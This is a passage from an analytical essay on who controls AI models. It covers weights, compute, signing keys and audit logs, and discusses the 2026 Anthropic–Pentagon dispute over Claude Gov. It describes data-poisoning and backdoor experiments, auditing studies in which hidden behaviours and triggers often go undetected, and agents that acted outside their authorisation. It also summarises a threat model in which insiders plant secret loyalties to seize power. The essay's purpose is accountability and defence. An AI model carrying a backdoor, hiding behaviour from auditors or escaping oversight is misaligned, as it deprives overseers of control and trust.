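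The measure of success was how much more unpredictable the model's text became with the trigger than without it. A rise of more than 50 on the scale used meant visibly degraded text. The rise was over 200 for every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

Until then, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. In this experiment, the number of documents mattered instead. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

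420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%.

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set, about 20 times their share of the other model's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both models.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Developers often obtain fine-tuning data from contractors, and an attacker might be able to get a job with one.

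The experiment undermines the idea that a huge training set protects a model by diluting a few bad documents, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages could corrupt a leading commercial model. Those models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and writing gibberish is simpler than, say, quietly favouring one government. In a related test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers apply before release.

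### How well can auditors find hidden behaviour?

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the fourth had no access to the training data. A customer auditing a hosted model would usually lack that access too.

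In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on a larger scale. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

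The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used another AI model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools for examining a model's internal calculations helped on some models but did worse overall than the best questioning methods. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

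These figures could underestimate what a good audit can achieve, because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. They could also overestimate it, because planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training, as Sheshadri and colleagues warn. An auditor who doesn't know the answer also has to decide which of the ten guesses, if any, is right.

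Backdoors are harder to find by questioning because the auditor may never use the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and assumed that the defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but didn't know the trigger. Methods that search for a trigger by following the model's gradients found other strings that made the model misbehave, but never the one the attacker had planted.

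A simpler method worked wherever the backdoor was effective. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens on some 150 questions and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the feared behaviour. But they had put the real trigger on the list, so the test shows only that a defender can recognise a trigger after trying it. Testing every pair of those tokens would take about 576 million trials, and a trigger can be much longer than two tokens. Some of the backdoors had no fixed trigger phrase. One made the model write negatively about a famous person whenever that person came up.

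Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner looks for triggers that a model memorised during training and may repeat when left to write freely. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good result, but 13 models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) let a model with a backdoor connected to Harry Potter write freely, and only one of 512 outputs came close to the trigger.

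Finding a backdoor is a strong reason to withhold a signature, but a search that finds none is weak evidence that the model is safe. It would help if the developer had also recorded where its training data came from, because auditors could then search the data as well as the model.

### What else would need access control?

Someone who wanted to know why a system's behaviour had changed would need records of more than its weights.

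| Object | What a change record should show |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The full text the model received, its author and its approvers |
| Routing rules | Which model version answered each request |
| Filters | The rules in force and any customers exempt from them |
| Connected tools | What the model could use, with what permissions, and what came back |
| Training data | Where each batch came from, who added it and which weights resulted |

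*Prompt Fencing* (2025) points out that existing standards for signing models don't cover prompts, and proposes signing the separate parts of a prompt. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a chip that signs a single hash of the system prompt, inputs, model and output, so that anyone checking the signature could detect a change to any of them. If xAI had offered this for Grok, a user could have seen that the reply about baseball came from a prompt that wasn't in the public log.

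Researchers have proposed similar protection for the other objects. *KNOX* (2026) signs the rules an AI agent works under, including its permitted tools, so that nobody can later substitute looser rules. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) treats each tool request from a model as a proposal, which software checks against a policy before signing. For routing, *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) uses a fingerprint of a model's internal activity to detect when a provider has switched from the model that auditors examined to a different one.

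A signature from the provider alone can't rule out a hidden prompt or filter. *AEX* (2026), which proposes a scheme for signing the replies of hosted models, states this limit explicitly. If the provider is dishonest, its signature shows only that it made the signed claim.

Tighter control also has drawbacks. Approval rules can delay urgent repairs, and publishing every prompt and filter would help people evade them. A company could publish only digests of the prompts and filters and show the full text to an auditor, but the public would have to rely on the auditor's judgement.

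Some failures would get past all of these controls. If a chief executive orders both reviewers to approve a political instruction, the record will show a properly authorised change. The record can later help establish who was responsible, but it can't reveal a backdoor that nobody knew was in the training data.

Other failures involve no change by staff. The web pages a search tool reads can change at any time, and users write their own instructions. In March 2026, X was investigating racist posts that Grok had generated in response to users' prompts, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026).

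An AI agent can also act outside its authorisation while its developer holds the weights, the compute and the keys. This happened to developers in 2026. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed within a week. To catch this kind of failure, a developer has to monitor its agents while they run and be able to stop them in time.

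## Which control prevails when their holders disagree?

A developer's power to stop its own model depends on where the model runs. In 2026 Anthropic told a US court that it couldn't switch off the copies of Claude the US military was using. That June, it disabled two other Claude models for every user within hours. The US government prompted both events by using its powers over contracts, federal computers and exports.

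### Two restrictions on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used a national security version called Claude Gov. The fullest public account of what happened next is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. A summary judgment decides a case without a trial when the important facts aren't in dispute.

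The terms for Claude Gov were looser than those for the commercial product. They allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

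Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. He wrote that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department objected to a private company limiting lawful military operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work and remove Claude from the military. He also raised the possibility of forcing Anthropic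 to keep supplying Claude under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the department and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he made the designation formal under two statutes.

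### Could Anthropic reach a model on a military network?

The government's written case was a four-page memo by Michael. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also feared hidden backdoors and "drift", a gradual decline in the model as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector answered in declarations to the court. They described how a model gets onto the department's systems:

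1. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the department or to one of its main contractors.
2. The department and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.
3. The department approves the model for use.
4. From then on, Anthropic can't log in to the model, change it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it.
5. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which goes through the same tests and approval.

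Running a model doesn't change its weights, so a deployed copy can't drift or get worse by itself. Its knowledge can go out of date, and someone can change the prompts and tools around it, but on a military network the department or a contractor would make those changes.

The two restrictions were contract terms, and the California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The commercial version of Claude runs with safeguards that can detect a harmful request and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. If an officer had used Claude Gov for a forbidden kind of surveillance, the only technical obstacle would have been whatever tendency to refuse Anthropic had trained into the model, and Anthropic might never have found out.

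The evidence about access came from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome. But the department controlled the networks and could have contradicted that evidence. The department said it was auditing its Anthropic software for malicious intrusions, but never claimed to have found one. On 17 March Michael still thought it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were telling the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". The court concluded that Anthropic undisputedly had no such access.

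### Poisoned updates

The remaining fear was that Anthropic would build something harmful into a future version. Isolating the network does not protect against that, because the department would install the new version itself. A saboteur could plant a backdoor like the one in the "Sleeper Agents" models. The year in the prompt triggered that backdoor, and any isolated computer could supply the year.

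The court rejected this as a basis for the designation because the department decides when to install a new version, so a hypothetical future model created no emergency. It also said the government had offered no evidence that its existing tests would miss a planted weakness.

The second reason depends on what the government proved, so a better-prepared case might have gone differently. The AI auditor in the AuditBench experiments often missed hidden behaviour even with the best tools, and realistic test prompts are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger. The department can refuse a bad update if it recognises one, but research gives it little reason to be confident of recognising one.

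But that weakness applies to every supplier, so a department that excluded everyone capable of poisoning a model would have to train its own. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the court added that many defence software vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

### Trust

To single out Anthropic, the government had to argue that the company was less trustworthy than its rivals. In his memo, Michael complained that it was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also relied on two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. In the other incident, an unnamed Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor questioned the use of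 Claude in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic itself put press reports in the record that identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

The California court didn't see how these facts could lead anyone to expect sabotage. It found that Anthropic was unique only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. The government's conduct also suggested that it didn't really fear the company. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

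The court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused the statute, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. It rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. It also said the department could choose another supplier.

A customer can reasonably distrust a supplier without proof of past sabotage, and a military has more reason than most to be cautious. But a proportionate response would have been to use the ordinary procurement process to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had already offered to help the department do.

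### The appeals court and the model's training

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), and Anthropic challenged it separately in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering in how the military obtained AI during a conflict.

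On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

The outcome depended largely on the statute's wording. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had no reason to doubt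 that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", according to RedState.

The majority also thought the facts made it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence the majority relied on, which was that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. The California court drew a different conclusion from similar material, stressing that Anthropic had resolved the refusals and had told the department it had no objection to the operation. The appeals court asked only whether the secretary's concern was reasonable.

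The majority identified a kind of control that doesn't depend on access. The effects of training stay in the weights, so a refusal that Anthropic trained into Claude would still operate on a network Anthropic can't reach, and Anthropic couldn't switch it off. An officer in the middle of an operation faces the same problem whether the model stops helping because someone shut it off that morning or because of a decision made in training a year earlier.

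The difficulty with the majority's reasoning is that every maker of a complex product decides in advance what the product will and won't do. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought FASCSA required malicious intent. The majority's reasoning also doesn't fit the two restrictions at the centre of the dispute, which were promises in a contract. The refusals at the CDC came from the commercial version of Claude, which the department wasn't using.

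Both rulings stand for now because they concern different statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that one designation remains in force and a permanent injunction blocks the other. Contractors don't have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

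Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

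### Stopping Claude from the customer's side

Neither court ordered the department to use Claude or ordered Anthropic to drop its restrictions. The department could stop using the model on its own systems whatever the judges decided. The litigation was about how far it could also exclude Anthropic from business with others.

Within hours of the president's post, several agencies used their power as customers to stop using Anthropic's models. The Office of Personnel Management immediately blocked access to Claude, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the service it runs for other agencies, and the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewall blocks. But the defence department gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Blocking a website takes minutes, while removing a model from military software takes longer because someone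 has to find everything that depends on it and install a replacement.

Hegseth's ban on contractors went further than any of this, because it was meant to stop them from dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military. The government later conceded that no statute authorised it. The ban could still have hurt Anthropic badly, even with no technical control behind it. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures together would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if they stood. The California court suspended them on 26 March, 27 days after the president's post.

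### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Export controls traditionally stop goods, designs or files from leaving the country. When foreigners use a hosted model, its weights stay where they are, and only prompts and responses cross the border. A government that wants to prevent such use therefore has to make the model's operator block their access.

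The directive restricted access by nationality, which the usual access credentials don't record. When an insurer's claims handlers share one service account, Anthropic can't tell them apart or determine their nationalities. Blocking foreign internet addresses would be a poor substitute, since it would miss foreign nationals living in the United States and cut off Americans abroad. American export law has long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so filtering by location might have left Anthropic in breach.

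A company in that position can comply immediately only by blocking all users. It could check each user's citizenship instead, but that would take time, rely on business customers to check their own staff, and require the company to collect sensitive documents. Shutting down the models was the safest legal choice for Anthropic, but it was also the most disruptive option for customers the directive didn't cover.

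The case for such a directive is strongest if a model gives foreign attackers an ability they can't get elsewhere, since a short interruption is then worth accepting for time to assess the danger. A government can impose the control quickly and remove it if the danger proves smaller than it feared. The case against is that defenders lose the model too, including companies in allied countries, while a determined foreign government may find a comparable model or get access through an American intermediary. A sudden suspension also shows foreign customers that the US government can interrupt a service they depend on, which gives them a reason to prefer models they can run themselves.

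The suspension was easy to reverse because disabling a hosted model leaves its weights intact, so Anthropic didn't have to retrain or redistribute anything. If the government had ordered it to delete the weights, lifting the order alone would not have restored the models without a saved copy.

### Why Anthropic could stop one model and not the other

The most important difference is who ran the machines. Anthropic controlled the service people used to reach Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it could refuse every request. The department and its contractors ran Claude Gov, and Anthropic had no connection for sending it commands. An agency with its own isolated copy of Fable 5 could have kept using it in June, unless the agency obeyed the directive.

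Anthropic had some influence over the department because it could have declined to supply the next version of Claude Gov. But the installed copy would have kept working while competitors' models improved, so a refusal might have taken months to matter. Anthropic can replace a model on its own service without asking the customer, whereas each Claude Gov update also needed the department's testing and approval, so either party could block it.

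The government was able to stop Fable 5 by giving Anthropic a legal order, though it neither ran nor owned the model and held no key to it. The order was enough because Anthropic is an American company that has to obey American law, and it was able to carry out the order. The same order would not have stopped a copy that a foreign state had stolen. If Anthropic had published the weights, people who had already downloaded them could have ignored the order.

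In the Pentagon dispute, the government gave its orders mainly to its own agencies and contractors because they were running Claude. Anthropic couldn't have carried out an order to shut down Claude Gov. The government also found it harder to make Anthropic build something than to make people stop using what existed. Only Anthropic's staff could readily train a new Claude without the refusals the Pentagon disliked. The government might have been able to compel them under the Defense Production Act, but Hegseth only threatened to use it, so no court has decided whether the law allows that.

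### Four arrangements compared

In the first arrangement in the table, the developer runs the model. In the second, a cloud company runs it and sells access, as AWS does on Bedrock. In the third, the model runs on an isolated network like the department's, and in the fourth, the developer has published the weights. The table shows who can do something in practice, whether or not a law or contract forbids it.

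| | Developer-hosted | Rented cloud | Customer's isolated network | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the weights? | Developer | Developer and cloud company | Developer and customer or its contractor | Anyone |
| Who operates the compute? | Developer or a data centre it rents | Cloud company | Customer or its contractor | Each user |
| Who issues access credentials? | Developer | Cloud company | Customer | Each user |
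| Run | Developer | Cloud company | Customer | Anyone with enough hardware |
| Instruct | Developer and its customers | Customers, and the cloud company if it adds instructions | Customer | Each user |
| Alter | Developer | Developer supplies new weights and the cloud company installs them | Developer supplies new weights and the customer installs them; the customer can change prompts and tools alone | Each user, for their own copy |
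| Stop | Developer, for everyone; the data centre, for its machines | Cloud company, for its own customers | Customer | Each user, for their own copy |
| Copy | Developer | Developer; the cloud company too, unless hardware prevents it | Developer; the customer too, unless hardware prevents it | Anyone |

From left to right, the developer loses the power to stop the model before it loses influence over how the model behaves. On the isolated network, the developer can't stop the model but still trains every new version. With open weights, a user can train the model further and doesn't have to accept later versions.

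When a cloud company also runs a developer's model, the power to stop the model is divided between them. If a government directed the developer to suspend the model, the developer would have to ask the cloud company to act, rely on a contract term, or wait for the government to order the cloud company directly. The suspension would be worldwide only once every operator had complied.

The isolated network protects the customer best against being cut off, but the customer also gets the least help there if something goes wrong. Anthropic can't see prompts to Claude Gov, so it couldn't notice that someone was misusing the model or that the answers had become worse. Complaints from many users of the hosted service helped reveal the faults of August 2025. A small group of officers on a closed network would have to notice a similar problem themselves and describe it to Anthropic without revealing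 secrets.

### Speed, reversibility and signs of misuse

The controls also differ in how fast they work and how easily someone can undo them.

| | Weights | Compute | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Deleting the only running copy works at once; withholding a new version may take months to matter | Switching off machines takes seconds; refusing to sell new chips can take years to matter | A cancelled credential blocks the next request; a withheld decryption key matters when a server next loads the model |
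| Reversibility | Nobody can recall a stolen or published copy | An operator can switch the machines back on | The holder can issue a new credential, but the loss of a decryption key may be permanent |
| Detectability | Theft leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice | Users notice a shutdown at once; hidden chips are harder to find | A thief's signature or login looks like the owner's |
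| Typical failure | An insider or intruder copies the file | The user moves to another supplier | Someone uses a valid key for an act its owner didn't intend |

A mistake with weights can be permanent, while a mistake with compute or credentials usually causes an interruption that someone can end, like the one in June.

Speed matters most in an emergency. If an AI agent is attacking a hospital's computers, banning chip sales or cancelling the key that signs new versions won't stop the version already running. Somebody has to switch off the machines running the agent or revoke its credentials. Keeping a model away from a rival government for years requires guarding the weights and possibly restricting chips, because a government that has both can issue its own credentials.

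### How each control depends on the others

An AI service needs weights, compute and permission to use them. Each holder can therefore stop the service by withholding what they have, but none can run it alone. For example, Anthropic could stop Fable 5 without consulting its users, and they couldn't keep it running by staying logged in.

Control over model weights depends on keys and hardware. Encryption does not protect the weights once an outsider has the decryption key. A trusted execution environment keeps an operator from copying the weights, but only while a signing key inside the chip stays secret.

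Compute also depends on weights and, for some chips, on signing keys. A data centre can't offer Claude without its weights, however many chips it has. Ordinary chips run without anyone's signature, but a chip that needs an expiring licence would stop if the licensing authority withheld its signature, and the chip's owner couldn't override that decision.

Signing keys have effect only if machines enforce them. The department's approval of a new Claude Gov model has effect because the department or its contractors control the servers on which the model would run.

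The Pentagon dispute could have gone differently if Anthropic had used these dependencies. It could have encrypted Claude Gov and required the servers to obtain a new signed permit every three weeks. Protected hardware would have prevented the department's administrators from bypassing the check, so Anthropic could have stopped the model by withholding a permit, even without a live connection. But that would have been very close to the remote switch Michael feared, and a military customer would have had good reason to refuse it. The department could have accepted such a system if it held the permit key, or if neither side could withhold a permit alone, but either change would have taken away Anthropic's power to enforce its restrictions.

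A holder's refusal is also less effective if the other side has an alternative. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic partly because he had other vendors, and Anthropic could refuse partly because it had many customers outside the government. The ban on contractors was an attempt to take away some of those customers. A supplier with an irreplaceable model would have been in a stronger position, but the government would also have had more reason to use the Defense Production Act.

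## Does any one control secure accountability?

Anthropic and the Department of Defense had to justify their conduct in 2026 because Anthropic sued and the judges could rule against either side. Their control over Claude did not oblige them to do so. A developer that can switch off a model, or a customer that can refuse an update, may be able to do so without giving anyone a reason. Control alone does not meet the four-condition test, which requires attribution, limits set beforehand, a record the actor can't rewrite, and a separate body that can demand reasons and impose consequences.

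### Perfect control and nobody to answer to

Suppose a developer reaches SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale. Nobody has stolen its best model, and two employees must approve every use of the weights. The chief executive tells two subordinates to load a version without safeguards, then uses it to plan a campaign against a senator who is investigating the company. The approval system works as designed, and the log names everyone involved. But the company owns the log, the chief executive writes the rules on who may use the model, and no regulator knows that this version exists. The arrangement meets the first condition only inside the company.

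Control over compute can fail in the same way. Imagine a country with one large data-centre operator, whose contracts let it end any service without explanation. After a newspaper publishes an unflattering article about the operator, the operator shuts down the machines that run the newspaper's research tools. Everyone can see who did it, and the newspaper has its own record of when the service stopped. But the contract did not limit the operator's right to end the service, and no court or regulator has the power to review the decision.

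Suppose seven officials share a signing key, and five of them must approve each new version of a government's AI system. They never lose a share of the key, and they publish every signature. All seven approve a version that ranks the governing party's instructions above the law. The signatures would identify them if each official signed with a separate key. The threshold prevents any one of them from acting alone, but it doesn't limit the seven as a group. If the party also controls the courts, nobody can make them explain themselves.

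### Where to attach duties first

Lawmakers who wanted to regulate only one of the three controls would have a reasonable case for each.

The case for controlling weights is that anyone who runs, alters or steals a model needs a copy of them, and a careful developer keeps few copies. The developer is easy to identify because few organisations have the resources to train a leading model. A duty to account for every copy would cover secret internal use and sales to governments, both of which a law about public chatbots could miss. But the duty would achieve little once someone had published or stolen the weights.

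Compute has the advantage that a running model uses chips and electricity even if its developer keeps it secret. If the developer rents its machines, the data centre has usage records that the developer can't edit. Those records could expose a large secret project even if an executive controlled every log inside the company. However, they wouldn't show what the project was for, and a developer that owned its data centres would keep the usage records itself.

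Signing keys can meet several requirements of accountability at once. A company could require a signature for each important act, such as loading weights, changing a system prompt or exempting a customer from a filter. The signature would limit who could act, identify the key they used and provide evidence they couldn't later alter. But an engineer who can turn off the signature check can still act without signing.

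| Condition | Weights | Compute | Signing keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Access logs can name whoever opened the file | The operator knows the customer, but often not the individual | A signature identifies a key, and a person if nobody shares it |
| Limits set beforehand | Access rules, usually the developer's own | Contracts, licences and export rules | Machines can refuse an act that lacks enough signatures |
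| Record the actor can't rewrite | Only if someone else keeps a copy of the log | A rented data centre's usage records | Signed entries in a public log |
| Separate body with power | No | No | No |

Signing keys are the best single control for a system whose machines enforce them, because they can help with three of the four conditions. The fourth condition requires a separate body, which a law, a contract or a constitution has to create because no technical control can.

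### The danger from insiders

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. The report treats an AI company's leaders as a possible threat, whereas most security planning assumes they are the people to protect. It argues that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI could seize control of a state, even an established democracy.

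Its argument starts from the fact that dictators have always needed other people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this check if they obeyed one leader. The systems might obey that leader openly, or someone might train them to be secretly loyal to a person outside the chain of command.

Exclusive access is dangerous even if no army or government uses such systems. Forethought expects companies to withhold models with superhuman skill at hacking, strategy or weapons design from the public, and later from most of their own employees. A chief executive could still demand unrestricted access, citing productivity, as could a head of state, citing national security. Once AI can do AI research, companies will also need fewer of the researchers who now use their strongest models. A handful of people could then have abilities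 that nobody else knows about, and use them to hack military systems or give the next generation of models a secret loyalty. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

All of this depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields, which the report says many researchers and industry leaders consider plausible within five or ten years. It also depends on the group having a large lead over everyone who might stop it. Forethought accepts that several competing projects would reduce the danger, since their systems could monitor one another. The report's scenarios and historical comparisons don't establish how likely a coup is. Its point about access also applies to smaller abuses. The chief executive who targets a senator doesn't need an army, but does need a capable model and a lack of oversight.

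#### Security that binds the chief executive

Forethought recommends security measures that would protect against a company's most senior people as well as outsiders. A company could require several people's permission to access models that lack safeguards, or allow access only through an interface that logs and monitors every use. It could also avoid training such models. Different teams would handle different stages of development, and several people would review all the code.

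The company would also hash each model's weights immediately after training and store the digest in several safe places, to detect later tampering. This wouldn't stop an executive from copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy. The report acknowledges that this gap is hard to close, because researchers fine-tune models constantly and any run could remove the safeguards. It suggests requiring more approvers for projects that use more compute.

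To test these defences, testers would try to obtain an unguarded model and plant a secret loyalty under realistic conditions. Independent auditors would examine the model's internals and training data and, ideally, the training code and its change history. They would probably need all of this because hidden behaviour is hard to find.

Forethought also wants access to dangerous capabilities shared among a limited group, such as auditors, government safety institutes and representatives of more than one branch of government. Giving everyone access could help terrorists, and giving it to only one person could help that person seize power. People who protect critical systems would get powerful hacking tools first, and several parties would monitor their use of the tools.

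A determined leader might dismantle these safeguards. Forethought replies that some, such as the terms of a government contract, take two parties to change, and that removing other safeguards would provoke resistance. It also expects many abuses to be opportunistic, which safeguards could prevent by removing easy opportunities.

### Do fewer people mean fewer witnesses?

Tighter security can make insider abuse easier to hide. Some experts RAND consulted wanted at most a few dozen people to have authorised access to a company's weights. That leaves fewer people who could steal the model, but also fewer who could notice if the chief executive misused it.

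A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each employee who learns of an abuse has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of n witnesses will do so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

A report is almost certain with 200 witnesses, but the chance falls to 64% with 20 and 14% with three. These figures assume that witnesses act independently, which real witnesses don't. Each of the 200 may assume that somebody else will speak up, and an executive may choose the three for their loyalty.

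One reply is that a company can admit outside evaluators without letting them steal the weights. They could read usage logs, question the model and study its internals through a restricted interface like the one RAND recommends for employees. An evaluator could still leak a trade secret or a dangerous answer, but the company could vet ten evaluators more easily than a thousand employees.

Evaluators can replace the missing witnesses only if they see what those witnesses would have seen. A developer could show them its public model and selected logs while running a secret version elsewhere. Compute records would help evaluators detect this. If a data centre's chips ran for a total of 10,000 hours in a week and the logs accounted for only 6,000, the evaluators would know to ask about the rest. Records from an outside data centre would be more reliable than records from one the developer owned.

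External auditors need to be free to report what they find. An auditor whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss has a reason to soften criticism, and a confidentiality agreement could prevent disclosure altogether. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought suggests that internal teams do the deeper audits and external auditors do more limited ones. That would be better than no audit, but the internal teams would answer to the executives they were supposed to check.

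The objection is a good one against security that only removes people, but it is much weaker if evaluators have guaranteed access to complete logs and the right to take their findings to an authority. Ordinary employees would still be useful because they can come across things that nobody thought to ask evaluators to check. Forethought therefore recommends secure reporting channels and legal protection for whistleblowers.

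### How a transparency log works

An evaluator who reads a company's log needs to know that the company won't change it later. A transparency log makes such changes detectable. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that authenticate websites' keys. Google's engineers developed it after intruders at the Dutch certificate company DigiNotar issued a false certificate for Google's sites in 2011.

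A developer could use the same method to record changes to a model:

1. Whenever the developer approves new weights or a new system prompt, its software adds an entry containing the digest, the time and the approvers' signatures. New entries always go at the end.
2. The software hashes each entry, then combines the results in pairs and hashes again until only one digest remains. This structure is a hash tree, and the last digest is its root.
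3. The log's operator signs a summary containing the root, the number of entries and the time, and publishes it.
4. Independent monitors download the entries, recompute the root and check that each new summary extends the previous one.

With four entries whose digests are h₁ to h₄, the root is

R₄ = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values. Someone who wants to check that the third entry is in the log doesn't need the other entries. They hash the third entry themselves and ask the operator for h₄ and for H(h₁ ‖ h₂). With those two digests they can calculate the root and compare it with the signed summary. The number of digests grows very slowly with the size of the log. For a million entries it is about 20, or 640 bytes in all if each digest is 32 bytes.

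The tree also shows whether the operator has rewritten the past. If four more entries arrive, the new root is

R₈ = H(R₄ ‖ S),

where S is the root of the four new entries. A monitor who saved R₄ asks for S and checks the result. If the operator had altered the second entry, the first half of the new tree would no longer have R₄ as its root. The operator could hide the change only by finding a false value of S that made the equation work anyway, which a sound hash function makes impractical.

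A dishonest operator could keep two logs, showing one to the regulator and the other to customers. Each log would pass these checks on its own. Monitors can catch the operator by comparing the summaries they have received. Two signed summaries with the same number of entries but different roots prove that there are two logs. Independent witnesses can also countersign each summary, and users' software can reject any summary that lacks their signatures.

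These checks can't detect an act that isn't in the log, so servers or users' devices have to reject anything unlogged, as Apple's devices do.

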